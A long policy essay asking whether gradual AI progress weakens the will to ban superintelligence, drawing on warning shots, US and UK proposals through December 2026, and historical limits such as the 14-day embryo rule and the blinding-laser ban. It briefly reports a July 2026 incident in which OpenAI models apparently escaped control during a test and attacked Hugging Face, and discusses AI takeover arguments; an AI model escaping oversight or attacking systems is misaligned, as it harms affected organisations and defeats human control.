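Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argued in 2017 that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Grace (2021), in a reply, describes the psychology experiment behind the argument. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students answer a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When each sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 percent did.

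Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three real students. If the members of each group had acted as they would alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish, and that each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that no AI result would ever serve as such an alarm, because people would always be able to argue about what it meant. Gradual progress makes his prediction more likely to hold, since a result that closely resembles the last one gives nobody an obvious occasion to act.

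### A ban costs more the longer it waits

In March 2023, an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hardly anyone used such a system then, so a pause would have taken almost nothing from the public. The same limit in late 2026 would remove every leading chatbot and much of the business of two companies whose combined annualized revenue had reached $100 billion by July.

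Revenue also pays for lobbying. In *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, Lister (2006) lists "political power" as a separate mechanism from small change tolerance, one in which each step changes who has influence over the next. Voters could notice and dislike every AI release and still find that the companies had become harder to defeat.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to a September 2026 post in which President Trump warned that strong regulation would bankrupt AI companies, and predicted that AI and data centers would drive more economic development than oil, gold or the internet. Senator Sanders told Cappelletti that he thought Trump was mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy.

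However, a ban on superintelligence alone would let nurses and programmers keep the chatbots they already rely on, though it would disappoint investors who are counting on much better models. Dependence on AI is therefore a stronger argument against rolling it back than against stopping it from going further. AI's growth also creates opposition. According to Cappelletti, the share of Americans who are very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, and some of the worry is about local data centers.

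### Early warnings use up people's attention

*The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how a premature warning can lead people to dismiss later ones. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. The supplement argues that the most easily alarmed person always speaks first, about a system too weak to justify the alarm, so people are right to dismiss the warning. But they then remember the subject as foolish and ignore anyone who raises it again about a stronger system.

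In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could reasonably trust the company's next warning less.

How much credibility a warning loses depends on what it predicted. Lemoine made a claim about a system that already existed. If someone warns that a future model could escape human control, the fact that GPT-4 didn't escape does not prove them wrong. People often treat the two kinds of claim alike, as David Sacks did when he took GPT-5's modest reception as proof that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong.

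Later warnings have not always done worse than earlier ones, though. Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had all spoken out before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Repetition does not seem to have worn the message out, since his letter brought three senators with very different views of AI behind the same bill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that, unlike with earlier resignations, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Similarly, GPT-2's harmless release did not stop the US government from restricting Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. A warning's supporters and evidence may matter more than the number of warnings that came before it.

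### How small steps could build political will

OpenAI has argued since before GPT-4 that gradual releases make society safer. In February 2023 it described a strategy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a series of steadily better systems instead of building a very powerful one in secret. OpenAI argues that this lets people try each system, lets companies find mistakes while the stakes are low, and gives governments time to write rules.

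OpenAI earns money from releases, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Even if the argument is right, it falls short of what a supporter of a ban would want, because a society that adapts to AI might write good rules for it or might learn to put up with more. The strategy also gives people experience only with the models a company releases. They learn little about what happens before release inside the company, where the most capable models are.

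Katja Grace doubts that people need a fire alarm. In her account, concern normally spreads in stages. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another gets up to look, and a few risk embarrassment by warning of danger early. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences then found strong support for their hypothesis, and several countries banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. A few biologists started the debate over recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and some of their colleagues disagreed with them right up to the conference that set limits on the research. Climate change and Covid also led to a lot of caution without everyone ever agreeing at once.

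Grace is tentative about these cases, which she chose from those she happened to know. They show that people can act without an alarm, but not how often they do so in time. She concedes that fear of embarrassment probably makes groups slower than they should be, and that the usual process does not look "obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

Grace also notes that in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms work partly because an authority decided beforehand that everyone must leave when they ring, so nobody has to admit to being afraid. A legal threshold could do the same for AI. An official could stop a project because it had crossed the threshold, without first persuading colleagues that this particular model was frightening. People would have built the alarm themselves, so it would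 matter less that AI progress doesn't naturally produce one.

Gradual progress may also produce warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events short of catastrophe. If AI improves in steps, some models will be able to do something frightening before any can do something irreversible. A sudden leap could skip that stage. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 fits the description. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police about the attack before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate harm was limited, but Booth notes that a similar attack on a hospital or power grid could have been far worse. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026) reports that some people saw the incident as a warning shot.

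### How people could misread a warning shot

*Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives several reasons not to count on warning shots. An AI that could permanently defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system and suggest the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could reply that the real danger was bad people, and that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

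The supplement's main historical example is Covid. Before the pandemic, some experts already worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still debate whether the virus came from a laboratory, and that possibility alone might have been enough to end the riskiest experiments. But as of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted around the world. After the September 11 attacks, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock helps people who already have a plan, whether or not the plan addresses the shock.

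They also predicted that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, it would not be news. That proved wrong within a year, when the Hugging Face incident made news around the world. Their point about preparation has held up better. Representative Jay Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so they must have written most of it earlier. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the incidents to demand a vote on a 2025 bill that would set up a federal program to evaluate AI systems.

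The variety of proposals also supports the worry about misreading. Solender reports that members of Congress responded with plans for a human-operated "kill switch", a special House committee and a caucus for small AI businesses. A kill switch might have helped at Hugging Face if someone had noticed the attack in time, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Perhaps the alarm should fade

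All of this assumes that people ought to stay alarmed, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute. They see AI as a "normal technology", though an important one, like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because businesses have to reorganize before they can benefit from an invention. Factories, for example, needed nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and argue that drastic measures against it would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

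If they are right, someone who was terrified in 2023 and is calmer now has corrected a mistake. Some later evidence supports them, because AI has so far had little effect on total economic output or employment. But they expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, which people can do slowly and carefully. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so customers could not have prevented it by being careful. AI could be dangerous while developers are still testing it, even if it changes workplaces slowly.

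A decline in public alarm about AI would look like a correction if it followed tests showing that companies could reliably control their models, and like habituation if it happened only because time had passed. General concern among Americans has not faded since 2023, so this distinction applies mainly to particular fears, or to what may happen later.

### What politicians and campaigners did

Proposals for limits became stricter after 2023. If gradual progress wears down political will, they should have become rarer or milder. The table compares the main proposals, none of which had become law or binding policy by December 4, 2026.

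| Date | Proposal | What it asked for | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter | Six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4 | Release of GPT-4, eight days earlier |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | International agreement on forbidden uses and behavior by the end of 2026 | No single event |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No single event |
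| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | Audits, risk assessments and incident reports | Hugging Face disclosure, though the drafting began earlier |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban and temporary pause | AI cyberattacks and Coxon's resignation |
| November 2026 | UK prime minister's speech | International agreement that people must keep control of AI | Warnings that AI might soon improve itself |
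| December 2026 | MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Government power to block dangerous models | Months of incidents and warnings |

The two proposals from 2025 are the best evidence that people can call for a limit without a shock. The Statement on Superintelligence came out about eleven weeks after GPT-5, when much of the press thought progress had slowed. Its signatories were responding to where they thought AI was heading. But signing a statement requires little sacrifice, and neither proposal led a government to act.

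Events seem to explain the timing of most activity in Congress. Sanders and Casar called for a ban on superintelligence on September 3, 2026, "following a string of AI-powered cyberattacks" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). Coxon's letter came six days later, so it cannot have prompted their proposal, though it may have won the bill more support. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after the letter and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Cappelletti reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill by name.

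A week after the letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published an appeal to the Senate with allies ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers as reasons to act, but asked for binding safety standards and independent audits rather than a ban. By then, senators from both parties were also questioning OpenAI about Hugging Face (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

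Little of this reached a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the leading Senate proposals either. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not smother innovation and signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also named Trump's opposition as an obstacle. All of these obstacles could exist even if no one had grown used to AI.

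Solender suggests that Congress passes big bipartisan laws mostly after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the Capitol attack and the start of the Covid pandemic. The connection is loose, because the Capitol attack was not an obvious reason to pass an infrastructure law. If crises make legislators more willing to cooperate in general, an AI incident might lead to a law about something other than AI.

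The alarm outlasted the recess. By early December, nearly three months after Coxon's letter, members of Congress had proposed the toughest and most comprehensive AI bills so far, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require a license to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The power to limit growth addresses gradual progress directly, because it restricts the size of the steps as well as where they lead. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise 21 points in that time.

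The FRONTIER Act changed too. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The December version leaves stronger state laws in place, but it has lost its Republican lead sponsor, Obernolte, at least for now. A stricter bill with fewer supporters in the majority party is not clearly closer to becoming law, so a proposal's strictness is an unreliable measure of political will.

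Legislators elsewhere have enacted milder rules. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, but in 2025 he signed one that requires leading developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Cappelletti reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. These laws regulate how companies develop and release AI, but none bans AI above a certain level of capability.

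In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an early federal rule on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. The rule ended because voters had elected a president who opposed it, although concern about AI was still as high as when Biden signed it.

Trump became more willing to act within three months of denying the danger, though he still opposed strict rules, so his statements do not follow a path from alarm to boredom either. On September 14, 2026, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On October 4 he announced a government "Super Intelligence Force". In early November, according to Reuters, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they kept the United States from falling far behind China, but Bloomberg reported on November 19 that he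 opposed "any form of robust regulation". By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the new force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke more consistently in favor of a limit. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published on November 30, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called for countries to agree that people must always keep control. Britain plans to pursue such an agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Campaigners for red lines had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, so even a sympathetic government was working to a later date.

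Incidents therefore seem to have determined when politicians acted, but gradual progress helped make those incidents possible. We can't rerun the period with one sudden leap from GPT-4 to the models of 2026 to see whether Congress would have done more. Counting the sponsors of AI bills each month would be a partial test. The number should stall in months without incidents if legislators are responding to incidents, and keep rising if the trend itself worries them.

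### How many challenges could a ban survive?

Suppose that legislators do pass a ban. Each new model, election or trade dispute could then bring an attempt to weaken it. If the ban survives each challenge with probability 0.95, and the challenges are independent, its chance of surviving all of the first twenty is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A ban that looks safe at each challenge would therefore probably fail eventually. A new model has taken the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every seven weeks. If the ban were challenged each time that happened, it would face twenty challenges in less than three years. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving them all, it would need about a 99.5 percent chance of surviving each one.

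The probabilities are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on assuming that challenges are independent and equally dangerous. In every row of the next table, the ban has a 95 percent chance of surviving the first challenge.

| Assumption | Chance of surviving 20 challenges |
|---|---|
| All challenges are independent and equally dangerous | 36% |
| Challenges come in four groups of five, and the ban survives or fails each group as a whole | 81% |
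| The ban is either strong or weak, and nobody knows which | 74% |
| Each success cuts the risk from the next challenge by a fifth | 78% |
| Each success lowers the chance of surviving the next challenge by one percentage point | 4% |

In the second row, five challenges might all depend on the same election, so they count as one test and the ban faces four in total (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). In the third, there is a 90 percent chance that the ban is strong and survives each challenge with probability 0.99, and a 10 percent chance that it is weak and survives each with probability 0.59. The average is still 0.95. A weak ban would probably fail early, so one that had lasted through several challenges would probably be strong. Uncertainty about the ban's strength always makes long survival more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

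The fourth row assumes that each successful defense strengthens the ban. The risk of failure falls by a fifth each time, from 5 percent to 4 to 3.2, so the ban would have about a 78 percent chance of surviving even an endless series of challenges. The last row assumes that each defense wears out the ban's supporters, so the chance of surviving a given challenge falls from 95 percent at the first to 76 percent at the twentieth.

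Volokh's work gives reasons to expect that a ban on superintelligence could either gain or lose strength over time. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, people may conclude from a law's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound, so a ban could gain support just by remaining in force. But its defenders could also tire of resisting one small exception after another, or trade an exception for something they wanted more. Researchers could find out which was happening by recording how close each attempt to weaken the ban came to succeeding.

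The calculation also assumes that the first failure is final. That would be right if a company built superintelligence before legislators could restore the ban, but too pessimistic if legislators had time to restore it. The same arithmetic favors a ban that has not yet passed. If each new incident gave legislators an independent 5 percent chance of enacting one, they would have a 64 percent chance of doing so within twenty incidents.

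## Have other fixed prohibitions survived gradual technical progress?

The survival odds in the last calculation are made up, but governments have kept some real limits in place for decades while the technology below them improved. The table compares four of these limits.

| Limit | How close the technology was when the limit was set | How it approached | Who stood to gain from crossing | What happened |
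|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days for research on human embryos (UK law since 1990) | About halfway | Little change for decades, then a jump in 2016 | Researchers and, later, some patients | Still the law, but the UK regulator wants 28 days |
| Human reproductive cloning (bans from the late 1990s) | One cloned sheep | Species by species, reaching monkeys by 2018 | A few would-be parents and clinics | No confirmed birth |
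| Blinding laser weapons (1995) | Working weapons existed | It had already arrived | Armies and arms makers | The ban held, and other military lasers spread |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe (approvals blocked from 1998) | On sale in the United States | Steady spread outside Europe | Seed companies and some farmers | Very little planting, large imports, and a deal to ease rules for gene editing |

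### Fourteen days for human embryos

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through IVF, in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. A year later, a US government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory. *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* points out that keeping embryos alive at all was still difficult then, and that two weeks seemed like more than enough time for research.

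A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same 14-day limit in 1984. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, explains that most members thought the benefits of research justified destroying very early embryos. But they rejected a rule allowing any painless experiment, because it would let a scientist keep embryos alive for weeks under anesthetic. Warnock calls the choice of 14 days "intuitive" and perhaps sentimental, but she thought the law had to be definite, and she wanted Parliament to act before embryology went much further. The committee proposed that keeping an embryo longer be a separate crime, as well as a breach of a research license.

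Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. Research must stop at 14 days, or sooner if the primitive streak appears. The streak is a band of cells that marks the start of the body's axis. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research has a version of the rule.

For decades nobody could have broken the 14-day rule, because human embryos did not survive in culture beyond about a week (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021, *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*). In 2016, one team in the United States and another in the United Kingdom kept embryos alive for nearly two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The rule has therefore been seriously tested for only about ten of its 36 years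 in British law, and the technology reached the limit in one jump.

Scientists have obeyed the rule during those ten years while arguing against it. *The beginning of becoming a human* reports that every published experiment has stopped within the limit and that at least one article a year since 2016 has proposed moving it. Published reports can't show what happens in laboratories that don't publish, but there is no sign of open defiance. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* notes that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, and no longer because the embryos would die anyway.

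Professional guidance changed first, in 2021, when the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) took research beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited activities. Clark and colleagues, who drafted the change over 14 months, thought a blanket ban could hold back important work. Under the new guidelines, a specialist committee may consider such research if local law allows it and the public broadly supports it. Some members of the group opposed extending the limit. There was a reasonable case for waiting, since scientists had only just gained access to the second week of development and still had much to learn about it.

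The UK regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), went further. Its *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record a clear majority for asking the government to extend the limit to a new fixed maximum of 28 days. Nine of the 14 members present were lay people, so support for more research did not come only from professionals.

The staff paper behind the decision, the HFEA's *Law reform proposals 14-day rule* (2024), gives medical reasons. Many miscarriages happen between days 14 and 28, and many birth defects begin then. Studies have found that embryos at that stage have only the precursors of a nervous system, which weakens the worry that they might feel pain. The paper also warns that Britain could be "left behind" by other countries. It lists advisory bodies in the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden and researchers in China that favored or suggested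 some change, but reports no government that had made one. Fear of falling behind can evidently weaken a limit before any other country has relaxed its own.

Britain has not changed its 14-day rule. In Hansard (2026), the record of Parliament's debates, a government minister said in June that there was no time for immediate reform in the current session. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, had planned to publish a review that summer to inform new legislation, according to its *Reviewing the 14-day rule*, but by May the HFEA (2026) expected the report in the autumn. In early December the council was still asking people to consider three possible futures for the rule, as part of its *Public dialogue*.

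The timing of the campaign to move the limit on embryo research suggests that it was a response to blocked experiments rather than a result of people getting used to the research. Hardly anyone campaigned before the limit affected researchers' work, and the campaign began as soon as the limit stopped an experiment. The HFEA paper cites a 2022 poll in which 41 percent of the British public supported embryo research and 18 percent opposed it, but one poll can't show whether people have become more accepting of it. A ban that has lasted for decades without getting in anyone's way may be weak evidence of how it will hold up once it does.

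### Cloning people stayed taboo while IVF became ordinary

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 cloned eggs. Governments began to act long before anyone could have cloned a person. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a declaration against human reproductive cloning that November, and the Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature two months later. When a British court found in 2001 that the country's 1990 embryology law did not cover cloned embryos, Parliament closed the gap within weeks and set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

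Technologies related to human cloning became ordinary. Almost 21,000 babies were born from IVF in the United Kingdom in 2023, or one in 32 births, according to a minister quoted in Hansard. In the same debate, Baroness Deech, who once chaired the HFEA, recalled that when she started, the most pressing question was whether clinics should treat anyone but married couples. US regulators decided in 2008 that meat and milk from cloned cattle were safe to consume, and companies now clone pets for grieving owners. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys.

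Advances in reproductive technology have not made cloning people acceptable. Large majorities of Americans have told Gallup since 2001 that it is morally wrong. A company linked to a sect claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof. If people judged each reproductive technology only by how much it differed from the last, cloning would probably have gained at least some acceptance by now.

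Still, the ban on human reproductive cloning has faced little pressure. Most infertile couples who want a child can try IVF, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption, and very few want a genetic copy of someone. Cloning animals still fails often, so a doctor who tried it with people would risk many miscarriages and sick babies. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have done it there either. Low demand and medical danger may have prevented human cloning at least as effectively as the law has.

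The attempt to ban human cloning globally failed because some governments wanted the ban to cover more. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning people in 2001. Other countries insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, and the talks ended in 2005 with a nonbinding declaration. The Sanders bill, which includes a list of precursor traits and a pause on large training runs, could run into similar disagreement over its scope.

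One determined person can break a taboo, as happened with human gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The taboo recovered, since no clinic is known to offer the procedure. A ban on superintelligence might not recover from a single violation, because the first system built in breach of it could be impossible to recall.

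### A narrow ban on blinding lasers

Blinding lasers are an unusual case because the weapon came before the ban. By 1995 a Chinese company was marketing a laser that could damage eyesight from a great distance, and the US Army was developing one to mount on a rifle. The International Committee of the Red Cross had spent years gathering evidence from eye specialists and military experts. In October 1995 countries adopted a protocol to an existing weapons treaty that prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The US military canceled its rifle-mounted laser the same year.

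Armies gave up very little under the protocol. It does not cover lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or destroy equipment, even if they blind someone by accident. Soldiers may also use weaker lasers that dazzle people temporarily. An army has many other ways to stop enemy soldiers, and it has reason to fear that its own troops would go blind if both sides used the weapon.

Military lasers then became much more common. The US Navy put a laser weapon on a ship in 2014 to shoot at drones and small boats, and several countries have since developed stronger ones. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale. Familiarity with other military lasers apparently didn't lead to acceptance of blinding lasers, although secret weapons programs would be hard to detect.

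The wording would be hard to reuse for AI. A weapon's designers intend it to do something, and a court can examine their plans. But people could build a superintelligent system that causes harm without intending any, so a ban on systems "specifically designed" to disempower humanity would not cover the accident that worries many of the ban's supporters.

### Europeans did not warm to modified crops

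Genetically modified soybeans from the United States began arriving in Europe in 1996. The same year, after years of official reassurance, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef. Supermarkets soon removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. In 1998 several governments began to block all new approvals, and this unofficial moratorium lasted until 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules.

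The complainants won the case, but an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 is still the only modified crop that EU farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain. A 2015 law let each member state ban planting, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

In 2010, after 14 years of imports, opponents of genetically modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one in Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. By then, farmers in North and South America were growing modified crops on enormous areas, and European livestock ate them every day. This counts against the idea that people come to accept whatever surrounds them. Later surveys, which asked different questions, suggest that the subject moved down Europeans' list of food worries, but the restrictions remained.

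Shoppers lost little by refusing modified food, because the first modified crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but didn't make food tastier or noticeably cheaper. A person who gives up a chatbot, by contrast, loses something they use. Imports also kept Europe's policy affordable, because farmers could buy modified feed from abroad while their own governments barred them from planting modified crops.

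The rules are now easing for newer methods. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with gene editing, which changes specific points in a plant's own DNA, fell under the law on genetically modified organisms. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to exempt many of these plants from most of that law if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers would not qualify.

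This could be drift, with the industry using a new name to get what it previously could not. It could equally be learning, because the old law exempted plants whose DNA breeders had randomly mutated with radiation but covered plants with one precise edit. Either way, legislators moved the boundary by deciding that something new was on the permitted side, and long exposure did not make the older crops acceptable.

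### What the lasting limits have in common

A limit seems easier to keep when it prohibits a distinct act. A cloned child either has or hasn't been born, whereas a capability threshold for AI has a series of almost identical cases leading up to it. But the 14-day rule is a point on a scale, and it has lasted longer than the other three. Bans on distinct acts can also fail. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons and similar aircraft for five years. Several major powers declined to join when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, and both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War.

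The Hague ban also shows that acting early is not enough. Delegates agreed to it four years before the first powered airplane flight, when no air force or aircraft industry existed to lobby against it. The ban gave way later, when bombing became attractive. Acting early is not always necessary either. In 1987, countries agreed to cut production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although companies around the world already made them for refrigerators and spray cans. Setting a limit before an industry depends on exceeding it still helps, because there is less to give up and nobody to compensate.

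Each limit has also had defenders who would notice a violation. The Red Cross watches for blinding weapons, environmental groups and organic farmers fought modified crops, and the HFEA inspects embryo laboratories. But defenders can still lose. The campaign for the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines was one of the most admired in the history of arms control, and the campaigners won a Nobel Peace Prize. In 2025, five countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. They did so because their fear of Russia had grown, not because they had become used to the horror of landmines.

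An agency can also stop supporting a limit it enforces. The HFEA, which enforces the 14-day rule, now recommends replacing it. The HFEA may be right, since it knows the science better than most. But campaigners who want an AI limit to last can't assume that the agency enforcing it will always support it.

Legal substitutes reduce the pressure to loosen a prohibition. Would-be parents have IVF, armies have other weapons, and European farmers have imported feed. Embryo researchers increasingly have embryo models, which are clusters of stem cells that organize themselves somewhat like an early embryo. Clark and colleagues left these models out of the 14-day rule because most laws do not treat them as embryos. According to the HFEA paper, a French advisory body wanted to keep the limit for real embryos partly because researchers could grow models to the equivalent of 28 days.

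However, to find out whether models of the third and fourth weeks are accurate, scientists have to compare them with human embryos older than 14 days. The models were meant to make research past 14 days unnecessary, but the need to check them has become one of the arguments for allowing it. The rule has held so far, even though the HFEA's scientific advisers concluded that there is currently no other way to study that period.

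### Why 14 and not 15

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can coordinate without talking. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged it beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because they expected the other person to think of it too, even though nothing made it the best place to meet. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and he thought limits in war worked in a similar way. Two enemies can both recognize a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, while a rule of "some gas" would leave them to guess how much.

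Warnock seems to have understood this. She preferred a number of days to a stage of development because everybody could apply and check it, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". Writers still disagree about whether the number was arbitrary. Clark and colleagues call it "somewhat arbitrary", while *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* says there were specific reasons for it. Both views are partly right. Stopping at around two weeks has a biological basis, since an embryo then loses the ability to split into twins and its body axis starts to form. But two whole weeks are also easier to remember and defend than 13 or 15 days.

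A limit set at a focal point is easier to defend against small extensions than large ones. Almost nobody campaigns to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research to 15 days, for example. The HFEA's scientific advisers did suggest that small increases through secondary legislation, which ministers can pass more quickly than a full Act, might be preferable. But the HFEA chose 28 days, which is also a whole number of weeks. That date has a biological marker, the closing of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord, and after it scientists can study some tissue from miscarriages and abortions.

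Opponents fear that a 28-day limit would only be a step toward a later one. The HFEA paper contains a little evidence for this. Nine of the 15 members of Norway's biotechnology advisory board favored 28 days, with exemptions for special cases beyond it, and the HFEA's advisers mentioned milestones at five to seven weeks to which a limit might be linked.

A 14-day limit for embryos is counted from fertilization. Embryo models are made without fertilization, so the limit has no clear meaning for them. A precise time limit can become unclear when researchers develop a technique that skips the event that starts the count.

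### Making a line harder to move

Legislators can require more than a simple majority to change a limit. Suppose they vote once a year on repealing a ban, and support for repeal is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If support in each year is independent of the other years, the chance of repeal within ten years is as follows.

| Average support for repeal | Simple majority needed | Two-thirds majority needed |
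|---|---|---|
| 45% | 82% | Less than 0.01% |
| 55% | Nearly 100% | 9% |
| 60% | Nearly 100% | 62% |

With these illustrative numbers, a two-thirds rule protects very well against one bad year, such as a panic about falling behind a rival, but much less well against the kind of lasting change in opinion that normalization would produce.

Alcohol prohibition in the United States is a similar case. The ban was part of the Constitution, so repeal needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write the amendment, said in 1930 that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The ban was repealed three years later. Millions of people had wanted to drink all along, and the Depression had made the lost tax revenue harder to ignore.

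Ordinary legislative delay can also help preserve a limit. Changing the 14-day rule takes only a simple majority in Parliament. But in an article published by the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity, the regulator complained that some changes would mean reopening the whole Act, which rarely happens because Parliament is short of time. Parliament has revised the Act substantially only once, in 2008. The limit now survives partly because Parliament puts other bills first. Baroness Deech suggested in the June debate that ministers should be able to extend the limit by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. This would make it easier to move to 28 days if that is the right limit, but it would also remove the obstacle that has helped protect the 14-day rule.

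Delay from a crowded legislative calendar protects only existing laws and keeps a new ban on superintelligence from passing. A two-thirds rule would also make a weak ban harder to strengthen.

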